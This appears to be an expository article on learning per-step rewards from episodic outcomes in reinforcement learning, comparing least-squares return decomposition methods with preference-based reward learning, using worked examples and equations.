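# Learning reward from preferences between trajectories versus regression on episode returns

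## Episodic outcomes and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total numerical reward. The reward often comes late. A chess program, for example, receives its reward only when the game ends, after dozens of moves, some good and some bad. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto call trial-and-error search and delayed reward the field's two most distinguishing features.

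One remedy is to use completed episodes to learn a second reward function that gives the agent a reward at every step. Researchers do this in two main ways. Some fit per-step rewards that sum to each episode's score. Others keep only the ranking of the episodes and fit per-step rewards that reproduce it. The two methods start from the same data but make different assumptions about it, and they can produce different rewards.

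### Basic terms

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto set out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and picks an action $a_t$. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of reaching state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Dynamics are deterministic if each state and action can lead to only one next state, and random otherwise. Given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect the next state, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

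A per-step reward $r(s,a)$ is a number assigned to each state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent follows a policy from a starting state until the episode ends after $T$ steps, the result is a trajectory,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T).$$

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its per-step rewards,

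$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, where the expectation averages over the agent's own random choices and over the dynamics.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is. Write $G_t$ for the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onward. The value function is the expected return from a state when the agent follows $\pi$:

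$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,].$$

The Q-function is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,].$$

The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An advantage of 2 means that taking this action once and then returning to the usual policy earns two more points on average than following that policy throughout. With the advantages for its current policy, an agent could identify which actions to take more often.

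### Dense, sparse, delayed and episodic reward

Tasks differ in how often the environment gives a reward and how long after the action that earned it. A dense reward gives varied feedback on most steps, as when a walking robot is rewarded in proportion to its forward motion. A sparse reward is zero, or some other constant, on nearly every step, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty soda cans and gets a point for each one.

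The delay of a reward is separate from its frequency. A reward is delayed if it arrives some steps after the action that earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a watch repairer who must decide whether a repair will be profitable before part of the cost arrives with delivery. Such a task can have a reward on every step and still be hard, because the reward on a given step may result from an earlier decision.

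Purely episodic reward is the extreme case, in which the agent receives nothing until the last step and then a single number, the episodic outcome. Terminology varies, and Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, reserve "delayed" for this case. For their experiments, they modify simulated tasks with ordinary rewards so that every step gives zero reward except the last, which gives the episode's total.

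The episodic outcome can be such a total or something much coarser. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that sees an episode's states and actions and the sum of its rewards, but not the individual rewards. A win or loss at chess gives far less information. If a robot earns 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, without discounting, it gets the same return for a quick escape as for a slow one.

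A dense reward written by hand would avoid the difficulty, but such rewards often encourage the wrong behavior. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for the result of the game, since a program that earns points for captures may learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. People could instead score every step, but Efroni and colleagues point out that a person asked to rate each moment of a car's driving might refuse or take too long. A final outcome is easier to score and usually closer to what the designer wants.

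### Why a single final number teaches slowly

Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps caused an outcome. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961, and define it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small task in which the agent makes a series of choices, but only the first determines whether it reaches the reward. The later actions in a successful episode also precede the reward, so a single episode doesn't show which action was decisive.

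The simplest learning rules ignore the question and give every step the same credit. A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy in the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, G(\tau)\right],$$

which needs only the total, here undiscounted. The first factor is the change in the parameters that would make the actions in the trajectory more likely, and the second scales that change by how well the episode went. A brilliant move in a lost game therefore gets the same multiplier as the blunder that lost it. The average over very many games is still correct, because the brilliant move turns up more often in games that end well, but an estimate from a few games is mostly noise.

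Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and each step independently gives a reward of 0 or 1 with about even odds. The variance of one reward is about 0.25, and the variance of the total is about 25. Suppose also that choosing one action over another at a certain step raises that step's expected reward by 0.1 and affects nothing else. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 episodes with each action if the learner observes the reward for that step, but about 20,000 if it averages episode totals. The ratio equals the number of steps in the episode. Efroni and colleagues use a matching bound in their analysis. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, the noise in a total over $H$ steps has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{H}/2$, which is 5 for 100 steps.

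Real tasks are usually harder than this because an early action changes which states come later, and the later choices and the dynamics add further variation. Arjona-Medina and colleagues analyse the two standard ways of estimating a Q-function. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed an action, and these have high variance because they depend on everything that could happen afterwards. Temporal-difference methods update each estimate from the estimate for the next step, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias because the next estimate is wrong at first. When the only reward comes at the end, correct information must pass back through the whole episode, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to remove the bias can grow exponentially with the delay. Exploration adds to the difficulty. Efroni and colleagues note that a plain policy-gradient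 method may need a number of episodes exponential in their length if good outcomes are hard to find by chance.

The problem arises in training language models to act as agents, where the only feedback is often whether the task succeeded. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, describes trajectories of ten to more than a hundred turns. In one set-up for repairing software, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at the third turn, a method that credits whole episodes penalises dozens of correct later actions just as heavily. Zhang's survey counts 56 core methods for assigning credit in language-model training, published between January 2024 and July 2026. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a more recent proposal, still describes reliable credit for intermediate actions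 as a central challenge.

### Potential shaping

If a reward is too sparse to learn from, a designer can add to it, but this is risky. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard cautionary example, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly.

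Potential shaping is a form of addition that rules this out. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which gives a number to each state, and adds its discounted change to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole trajectory nearly all the additions cancel, since the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount:

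$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, the new return is $G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0)$. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy loses the same amount on average and the best policies remain the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives this derivation and notes that it holds for any dynamics. Without the condition on final states, one exit could have a potential of 5 and another a potential of 0. An undiscounted agent would then earn five extra points for leaving by the first exit, which might change its preference between the two.

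The same cancellation works from any state along the way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that shaping lowers both $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, leaving the advantage unchanged. Shaping therefore preserves the comparison between actions in a given state, even though the individual rewards may look quite different.

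*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves this result and a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a poor policy look optimal. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular environment.

A good potential can remove the delay altogether. If $\Phi$ is the value function of an optimal policy, the expected shaped reward for an action is that action's advantage under the optimal policy. This is zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent need only look one step ahead. But this potential requires the optimal value function, which is what the agent was trying to learn. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, and it is part of their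 reason for learning a dense reward from experience instead.

Bahrpeyma separates shaping, which keeps the original reward and adds to it, from methods that replace the reward or spread a fixed return over the steps. Many papers call all of these "reward shaping", which makes the distinction easy to miss. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover a learned replacement merely because it is dense, so one has to show separately that it leads to the same policies as the original reward.

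### Two strategies for learning per-step rewards

Return regression treats an episode's outcome as the sum of unobserved per-step rewards. It estimates these rewards, usually by least squares, so that their sum along each trajectory predicts the outcome. Many overlapping trajectories may be enough to identify the rewards, although a single total is not. Efroni and colleagues use this approach directly, while the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues predicts the return from the whole sequence and credits each step with its contribution to the prediction. Holmes and Chi also train a network to predict returns, but they do not require the rewards they extract from it to add up to the outcome. All of these methods assume that the differences between outcomes are meaningful, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 0 to 1.

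The other strategy compares the outcomes of two trajectories, labels the one with the better outcome as preferred, and fits per-step rewards that give the preferred trajectory the higher return. The technique grew out of work in which people judged pairs of trajectories. Memarian and colleagues replace the human judge with the environment's own sparse reward. The preference is the same whether the winner scored 4 against 3 or 4 against 0, so the score only needs to put trajectories in the right order, but the method discards any information in the size of the difference.

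### A running example

A very small task is enough to compare the two strategies. In each two-step episode, the agent first visits place A or B, then place C or D. Its choices alone determine where it goes, and rewards are not discounted. The hidden rewards are 3 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D.

| Trajectory | Hidden reward, first step | Hidden reward, second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
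| AC | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AD | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| BC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner receives only the first and last columns, which give the places each episode visited and the totals 4, 3, 1 and 0. It must work out a reward for each place from these.

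## Fitting per-step rewards to episode returns by regression

Return regression starts from a set of completed episodes, each with its trajectory and its episodic outcome $Y_i$. Its main premise is that every outcome is a sum of per-step rewards plus noise:

$$Y_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s^i_t, a^i_t) + \varepsilon_i .$$

The reward function $r$ is unknown but stays the same from episode to episode, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero for any given trajectory. The learner chooses the per-step rewards $\hat r$ whose totals come closest to the outcomes in squared error:

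$$\min_{\hat r}\ \sum_{i}\Big(Y_i - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\Big)^2 .$$

With finitely many states and actions, this is ordinary linear regression. Efroni and colleagues describe each trajectory by a vector $d_i$ that counts its visits to each state-action pair, so that its return is $d_i^\top r$. They also add a penalty on large rewards, with weight $\lambda$, which leads to the solution

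$$\hat r = \Big(\sum_i d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i d_i Y_i .$$

The penalty ensures that the inverse exists even when the data leave some rewards undetermined.

### The fit on the running example

Write A, B, C and D for the unknown rewards of the four places. The four episodes give four equations:

$$A + C = 4,\qquad A + D = 3,\qquad B + C = 1,\qquad B + D = 0 .$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives A − B = 3, and subtracting the second from the first gives C − D = 1. The last equation follows from the other three, so we can add any number to A and B and subtract it from C and D without changing the four totals. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared rewards, which is A = 2.5, B = −0.5, C = 1.5 and D = 0.5. The hidden rewards were 3, 0, 1 and 0, so each estimate is off by 0.5.

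The error is harmless here because every episode visits exactly one of A and B and exactly one of C and D, so the shifts in the two stages cancel. Every trajectory keeps its true return, and every policy therefore keeps its expected return. The shift is a case of potential shaping, with a potential of −0.5 for the point between the two stages.

The constant would matter if the agent could stop after the first place. The rewards A = 5, B = 2, C = −1 and D = −2 fit the four totals just as well, but an agent trained on them would stop at A, even though continuing to C would actually earn it another point. A few episodes that stopped early would have determined the constant.

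Because the last equation is redundant, a learner trained without BD could still predict its return as 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. The main benefit of assuming that returns are sums of per-step rewards is that the fit extends to combinations of steps that appear in no observed episode.

### Outcomes that are not sums

The same assumption can also make the fit useless. Suppose key A opens only door C, key B opens only door D, and the agent scores 1 for opening a door. Trajectories AC and BD then score 1, while AD and BC score 0. The least-squares fit gives each key and door a reward of 0.25 and every trajectory a total of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one choice over another.

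The remedy is to let the reward for a door depend on the key, either by including the key in the state or by learning rewards that depend on earlier steps. Both options add unknowns. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, note that in the worst case a learner would have to try every possible trajectory, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. They expect a sum of per-step rewards to be a good approximation for quantities such as the distance a robot runs or the time a route takes.

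An arbitrary score scale causes a milder version of the problem. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the fitted rewards by ten and changes nothing else. But squaring the scores in the running example gives 16, 9, 1 and 0, which no set of per-step rewards fits exactly. The best fit still ranks the four trajectories correctly, but each total is off by 1.5. In larger tasks, such errors can change which action looks best.

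Squared error is also sensitive to outliers. If a logging error changes the score of BD from 0 to 10, the fitted A − B falls from 3 to −2 and C − D from 1 to −4, which makes BD look like the best trajectory. More data reduces the effect of a single mistake, as does a loss that grows only linearly for large errors. Rescaling the scores doesn't help. In their Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues divide rewards by the largest seen so far, instead of keeping only their sign, as is usual. This preserves the ratios between rewards, but one extremely high score would shrink all the others.

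### Learning the rewards while acting

So far the episodes were given. An agent that collects its own has to choose policies that earn a high return and also produce informative totals. Efroni and colleagues measure success by regret, the total shortfall against an optimal policy over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*(s^k_0) - V^{\pi_k}(s^k_0)\big).$$

If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

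Their main algorithm repeats four steps. First, it computes the least-squares rewards from all episodes so far. Second, it adds random noise to these rewards, with more noise in the directions that the data determine poorly. This technique, called Thompson sampling, makes the agent sometimes act as if an uncertain reward were high and find out whether it is. Third, the algorithm estimates the dynamics from observed transitions and adds a bonus of roughly $T/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to the reward of each state-action pair, where $n(s,a)$ counts the visits so far. Fourth, it computes the best policy for these modified rewards, runs it for one episode and adds the result to the data.

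The regression uses the visits the agent observed rather than those it expected, so mistakes about the dynamics do not distort the reward estimates.

Write $S$ for the number of states and $N$ for the number of state-action pairs, and suppose that $N$ is at least $T$. Efroni and colleagues prove these bounds, up to constants and logarithms:

| Dynamics | Exploration method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
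| Known | Best plausible reward for each policy | $N\,T\sqrt K$ |
| Known | Thompson sampling | $N^{3/2}\,T\sqrt K$ |
| Unknown | Thompson sampling plus bonus | $N^{3/2}\,S^{1/2}\,T^{3/2}\sqrt K$ |

The method in the first row has the best bound, but finding its policy is computationally hard in general, while the others need only standard planning. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lowered the bound to about $\sqrt{N T^3 K}$, which is close to the best possible when there are many episodes. For 100 states and 4 actions, this is smaller than the bound in the last row by a factor of about 4,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

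When the state is a camera image, there are too many state-action pairs for guarantees that depend on their number to be useful. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) extends the guarantees to tasks in which rewards and dynamics depend linearly on known features, so they depend on the number of features instead.

Giving the learner partial totals within an episode, instead of only the full return, appears to reduce regret little. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode into $m$ equal segments and shows the learner the total reward for each. With known dynamics, the paper's upper and lower bounds on regret both grow like $\sqrt{TK}$ and do not depend on $m$, apart from logarithms. In simulations with 24-step episodes divided into 1 to 24 segments, regret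 varied only mildly. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had reached the same conclusion for tasks with finitely many states.

This is compatible with needing 100 times as much data to learn from totals when an action matters at only one step in 100, because a reward may recur within an episode. If a policy takes the same action in the same state on all 100 steps, the total contains its reward 100 times, while the noise has only ten times the standard deviation of a single step's noise. That one total is as informative as 100 separate observations of the reward. Worst-case bounds do not rule out a large benefit from finer feedback in a particular task.

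Wins and losses behave differently. Liu and colleagues also consider a yes-or-no label for each segment, whose probability is the logistic function of the segment's return. If per-step rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

and their lower bound shows that it is unavoidable. With 100 steps and rewards of up to 1, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$ for one label per episode and about 150 for ten. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so when success is almost certain, a better trajectory and a slightly worse one nearly always get the same label. In the simulations, regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose.

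*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) drops the additive reward and bases the label on features of the whole trajectory. Regret still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. But Liu and colleagues point out that the best policy may then have to depend on the history, and can be computationally difficult to find.

Regression also requires the learner to see which states and actions produced each total. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, prove that without this information regret must grow exponentially with episode length. The rewards must also stay the same. With known dynamics, Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes when losses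 come from a fixed distribution, but as the square root of that number when an adversary changes them. For the adversarial case, *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a regret lower bound of order $T^2\sqrt{NK}$.

### Rewards from changes in a prediction

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network to predict the final return at every point in the episode. It then rewards each step with the change in the prediction, instead of fitting a separate reward to it. If a bowler releases the ball well and the predicted score rises by 5, that step gets a reward of 5.

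In the running example, suppose the agent has so far chosen at random. The expected return is 3.5 after a visit to A, the average of 4 and 3, and 0.5 after a visit to B. A and B get these values as their rewards. Going from A to C raises the prediction from 3.5 to 4, so C gets 0.5. Similarly, D gets −0.5. These rewards also satisfy A − B = 3 and C − D = 1, so RUDDER differs only in its choice of the free constant. With this choice, the expected reward after the first step is zero, and the agent can judge A and B by their immediate rewards alone.

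Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The expected future reward is zero at every step exactly when the expected new reward for each step $t$ is the change $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$, where $Q_t$ is the Q-value of the state and action at step $t$ under the original delayed reward.

The new rewards depend on the policy. If the agent always went to C, the prediction after A would already be 4, and the reward for C would be 0.

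They also depend on the previous step, which lets RUDDER handle the keys and doors. After picking up either key, an agent that chooses doors at random has an expected return of 0.5, so choosing door C gets a reward of 0.5 after key A and −0.5 after key B.

The changes in prediction sum to the last prediction, which may differ from the actual return. RUDDER adds the difference as a final correction, so every episode keeps its true return. Poor predictions slow learning, but they don't change which policies are optimal.

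If the last state reveals the whole outcome, as when a game displays the score, the network can predict the return from that state and ignore the actions that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the differences between successive states. For Atari games, the input is the changes in the pixels together with the current frame. They use an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, because its prediction tends to stay constant until something relevant happens.

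The network can be small. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes an LSTM with 16 hidden units, trained on the error of its final prediction and, at half weight, on the errors of its earlier predictions. After every 25 episodes, the LSTM is updated once on 8 episodes from a store of 2,048.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks with delayed rewards. In one, the agent moves for 20 steps on a 15 × 15 grid. Going up and then right loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 at once and nothing later. Later moves don't affect the return. RUDDER learned such tasks significantly faster than the standard methods in 100 trials, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

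The results on 52 Atari games are less striking. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and trained PPO with and without it three times for 200 million frames. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. A 29 to 23 split in final scores could easily arise by chance between two equally good methods. The gains were considerable on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards (Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest). The researchers warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences, that it may produce spurious rewards, and that it may not be worth the extra training when rewards are not delayed. For Atari, they had to cut the episodes into pieces of 500 frames.

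*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's formula to the written reasoning of language models, treating each segment of text as a step. If the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a segment's reward is the change in the expected chance of success.

### Uniform redistribution and random subsets

A much simpler method gives every step of an episode the same credit. Ren and colleagues describe IRCR, which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng introduced in 2020. It sets the reward for a state-action pair to the average outcome of the episodes that contain it:

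$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid (s,a)\in\tau\,\big].$$

This requires no training. Dividing by the two steps of the running example gives 1.75 for A, 0.25 for B, 1.25 for C and 0.75 for D. These values are in the right order, but the gaps between them are half their true size.

Averaging can also rank places in the wrong order, because a place's average includes the rewards from other places in the same episodes. Suppose the agent has tried AD and BC nine times each, and AC and BD once each. The average outcome is 1.3 for episodes with C and 2.7 for episodes with D, so D looks better. Least squares on the same data still gives C − D = 1. New episodes can correct the order of the averages, which approach 4 for C and 3 for D once the agent nearly always starts at A.

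Ren and colleagues place their own method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), between uniform credit and least squares. They wanted to avoid a practical problem with long episodes: in a 1,000-step episode, the least-squares loss requires the network to compute 1,000 rewards to use a single outcome. RRD picks a random subset $I$ of $k$ steps and scales up their sum:

$$L_{\text{RRD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, I}\Big[\Big(Y - \frac{T}{k}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

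The scaled sum is right on average but varies with the subset. For any such estimate, the expected squared error is the squared error of its average plus its variance. The loss therefore splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{RRD}} = L_{\text{LS}} + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\cdot\frac1k\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where $L_{\text{LS}}$ is the mean squared error over whole episodes and the variance is taken over the steps within an episode. The second part penalises rewards that differ from step to step.

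For episode AC, with hidden rewards of 3 and 1, the estimate of the total at $k=1$ is 6 or 2, depending on which step the method picks. Both miss the true total of 4 by 2, so the loss is 4 even though the rewards are exactly right. Rewards of 2 and 2 would have no loss on this episode. If all episodes have the same length, the best solution for $k=1$ is IRCR's average divided by $T$. At $k=T$ the penalty vanishes and only least squares remains. When the method samples 64 of 1,000 steps, the penalty has about 1.5% of its weight at $k=1$.

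Ren and colleagues tested RRD on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which an agent controls a simulated body for up to 1,000 steps and receives only the total reward at the end. Over 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster and reached higher returns than IRCR, RUDDER and two methods that construct rewards in other ways. It also beat a version without the variance penalty on most tasks. Many sets of per-step rewards fit the data when each episode provides only its total, and agents evidently learned better from the smoother ones.

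The researchers then varied $k$ from 1 to 128. Larger subsets generally helped, but going beyond 64 clearly helped only on HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes on average. The hidden outcome was defined as a sum of per-step rewards, so none of these experiments tests the additive premise.

Diaster, the method in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023), is also designed for long episodes. It cuts an episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to give the two parts scores that add up to the return. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the score of the episode so far. This reward depends on the history, so a second network learns its average for each state and action. In the paper's MuJoCo and maze experiments, Diaster outperformed earlier decomposition methods.

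Each part's score can be any function of its steps, which is a weaker assumption than a sum over single steps. But the two scores must still add up to the episode's return wherever the cut falls. In the keys-and-doors example, a cut between the key and the door gives the same four equations, which cannot all hold unless the state at the door records the key.

### Attention maps and latent rewards

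ARES, a method by Holmes and Chi, trains a transformer to predict the return of a whole episode. The transformer combines information from different steps using attention weights, which set how much each step contributes. To find the reward for one step, ARES sets the weights of all other steps to zero in the row that produces the prediction, and uses the resulting prediction as the reward. These rewards need not add up to the episode's outcome. During training, the agent receives the reward stored for the state and action closest to its own.

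ARES needs only a fixed set of old episodes. Holmes and Chi tested it in 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm, with ten trials each. They first used episodes recorded while another agent was learning, which for the MuJoCo tasks came to a million or more steps. In ten of the 13 settings, the results came close to those of an agent trained on the true per-step rewards. The results were poor on HalfCheetah with both algorithms and on Swimmer with one. With small sets of random behaviour, often 2,000 steps, ARES beat training on the delayed reward in seven settings, roughly matched it in four and did worse in two.

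Holmes and Chi acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee. They give the example of a grid task where reaching the goal earns 100 points. If the learned reward is positive in some other state, the agent can keep returning to that state and never reach the goal.

Another way to make the regression easier is to describe each time step by a few relevant quantities. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) does this in a system that makes 12 decisions a week to help people stay active. A person's step count reflects ordinary habits as well as the system's actions, so a first regression estimates the part due to the actions. A second model uses this estimate and other measurements to give each decision a reward, with parameters chosen so that the 12 rewards match the week's total.

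Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, use a language model to choose the quantities that the reward is computed from. Their method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the state variables, and GPT-4o writes a program that turns a state and action into a few scores, such as height or stability. It writes several versions of the program, combines them into a better one and corrects that until it runs. A small network, trained with the usual least-squares loss, then converts the scores into a reward.

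For a task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up, this reduced 376 state variables to about six scores. The scores had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true reward, compared with 0.20 for the original variables. Without the step that checks the code, only 40% of the programs for the task ran.

Qu and colleagues compared LaRe with plain least squares, IRCR, RRD and Diaster on four MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each. LaRe learned faster and reached higher returns, and on some tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true per-step rewards. They attribute this to LaRe accounting for useful factors, such as stability, that the true rewards leave out. They also applied LaRe to teams of up to 30 agents, where it outperformed AREL and STAS, two methods built to divide credit among agents.

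In theory, the regret bound now depends on the number of distinct score combinations instead of the number of state-action pairs. This holds only if the true reward is a function of the scores. If the language model's scores leave out something that matters, the regression can't recover it, even with more data. The standard benchmarks may also overstate the method's performance, since their reward functions are public and could have been in GPT-4o's training data. This is less of a concern for *Triangle Area*, a task that Qu and colleagues designed themselves.

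## Turning episode outcomes into preferences between trajectories

Regression uses the size of every score, so an outlier or an awkward scale can distort the fitted rewards, whereas learning from preferences depends only on the order of the scores.

### Human comparisons and ranked demonstrations

The procedure for fitting rewards to preferences comes from work with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that had no written reward, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They then trained a neural network to give every step a reward, so that the preferred clip in each pair would have the higher total reward.

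This requires a rule that turns two totals into a predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat G(\tau)$ for the sum of the learned rewards along a trajectory or clip. The model gives the probability that the first of two is preferred as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat G(\tau_1)}+e^{\hat G(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G(\tau_1)-\hat G(\tau_2))}} .$$

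Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game from the difference between two ratings in a similar way. To train the network, one minimises the negative log-probability of the observed labels:

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{winner} \succ \text{loser}) .$$

A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the model confidently predicts the right winner. If the model is confidently wrong, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the totals, whereas a squared error grows with the square of the gap.

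With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, but people had to keep answering questions while the agent trained. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs only a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX fits a reward to the ranking with the same loss and then trains an agent on that reward. Because the reward is learned from what makes some demonstrations better than others, it may also favor behavior better than the best of them.

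For most of the eight Atari games they tested, Brown and colleagues turned 12 ranked demonstrations into 6,000 training pairs by cutting out clips of 50 to 100 frames. They labelled the clips in each pair according to the ranking of the full episodes. The clip from the better episode never started earlier than the other clip, which favoured rewards that rise as the game progresses. The trained agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. On Hero, the agent scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

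T-REX also tolerated some wrong labels. In a simulated hopping task, it performed well with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

In some experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Brown and colleagues also took most of their rankings from true returns. Both groups used the environment's score to test methods meant for human feedback, but the same procedure can be used to learn from the score itself.

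When an outcome is recorded only for a whole episode, a clip from the middle has no score of its own, a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues avoided. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper on robot control, notes that comparing short segments makes credit assignment easier, but that real robot data often contain only a success or failure label for each trajectory. The learner must then compare whole episodes or, as T-REX does, give each clip the label of its episode, even though that label may be wrong for the clip.

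### Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping

Memarian and colleagues built their method, Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping (SORS), from T-REX and the environment's own sparse reward. It alternates between learning a reward and learning a policy:

1. The agent acts at random for 2,000 steps and stores its trajectories in a buffer.
2. It continues with its current policy and adds the new trajectories. Once the buffer is full, they replace the oldest ones.
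3. After every 1,000 steps, SORS draws random pairs of trajectories from the buffer and labels the one with the higher return from the environment as preferred.
4. It trains the reward network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, in 100 updates of ten pairs each.
5. The agent goes on improving its policy, using the latest learned reward in place of the environment's reward.

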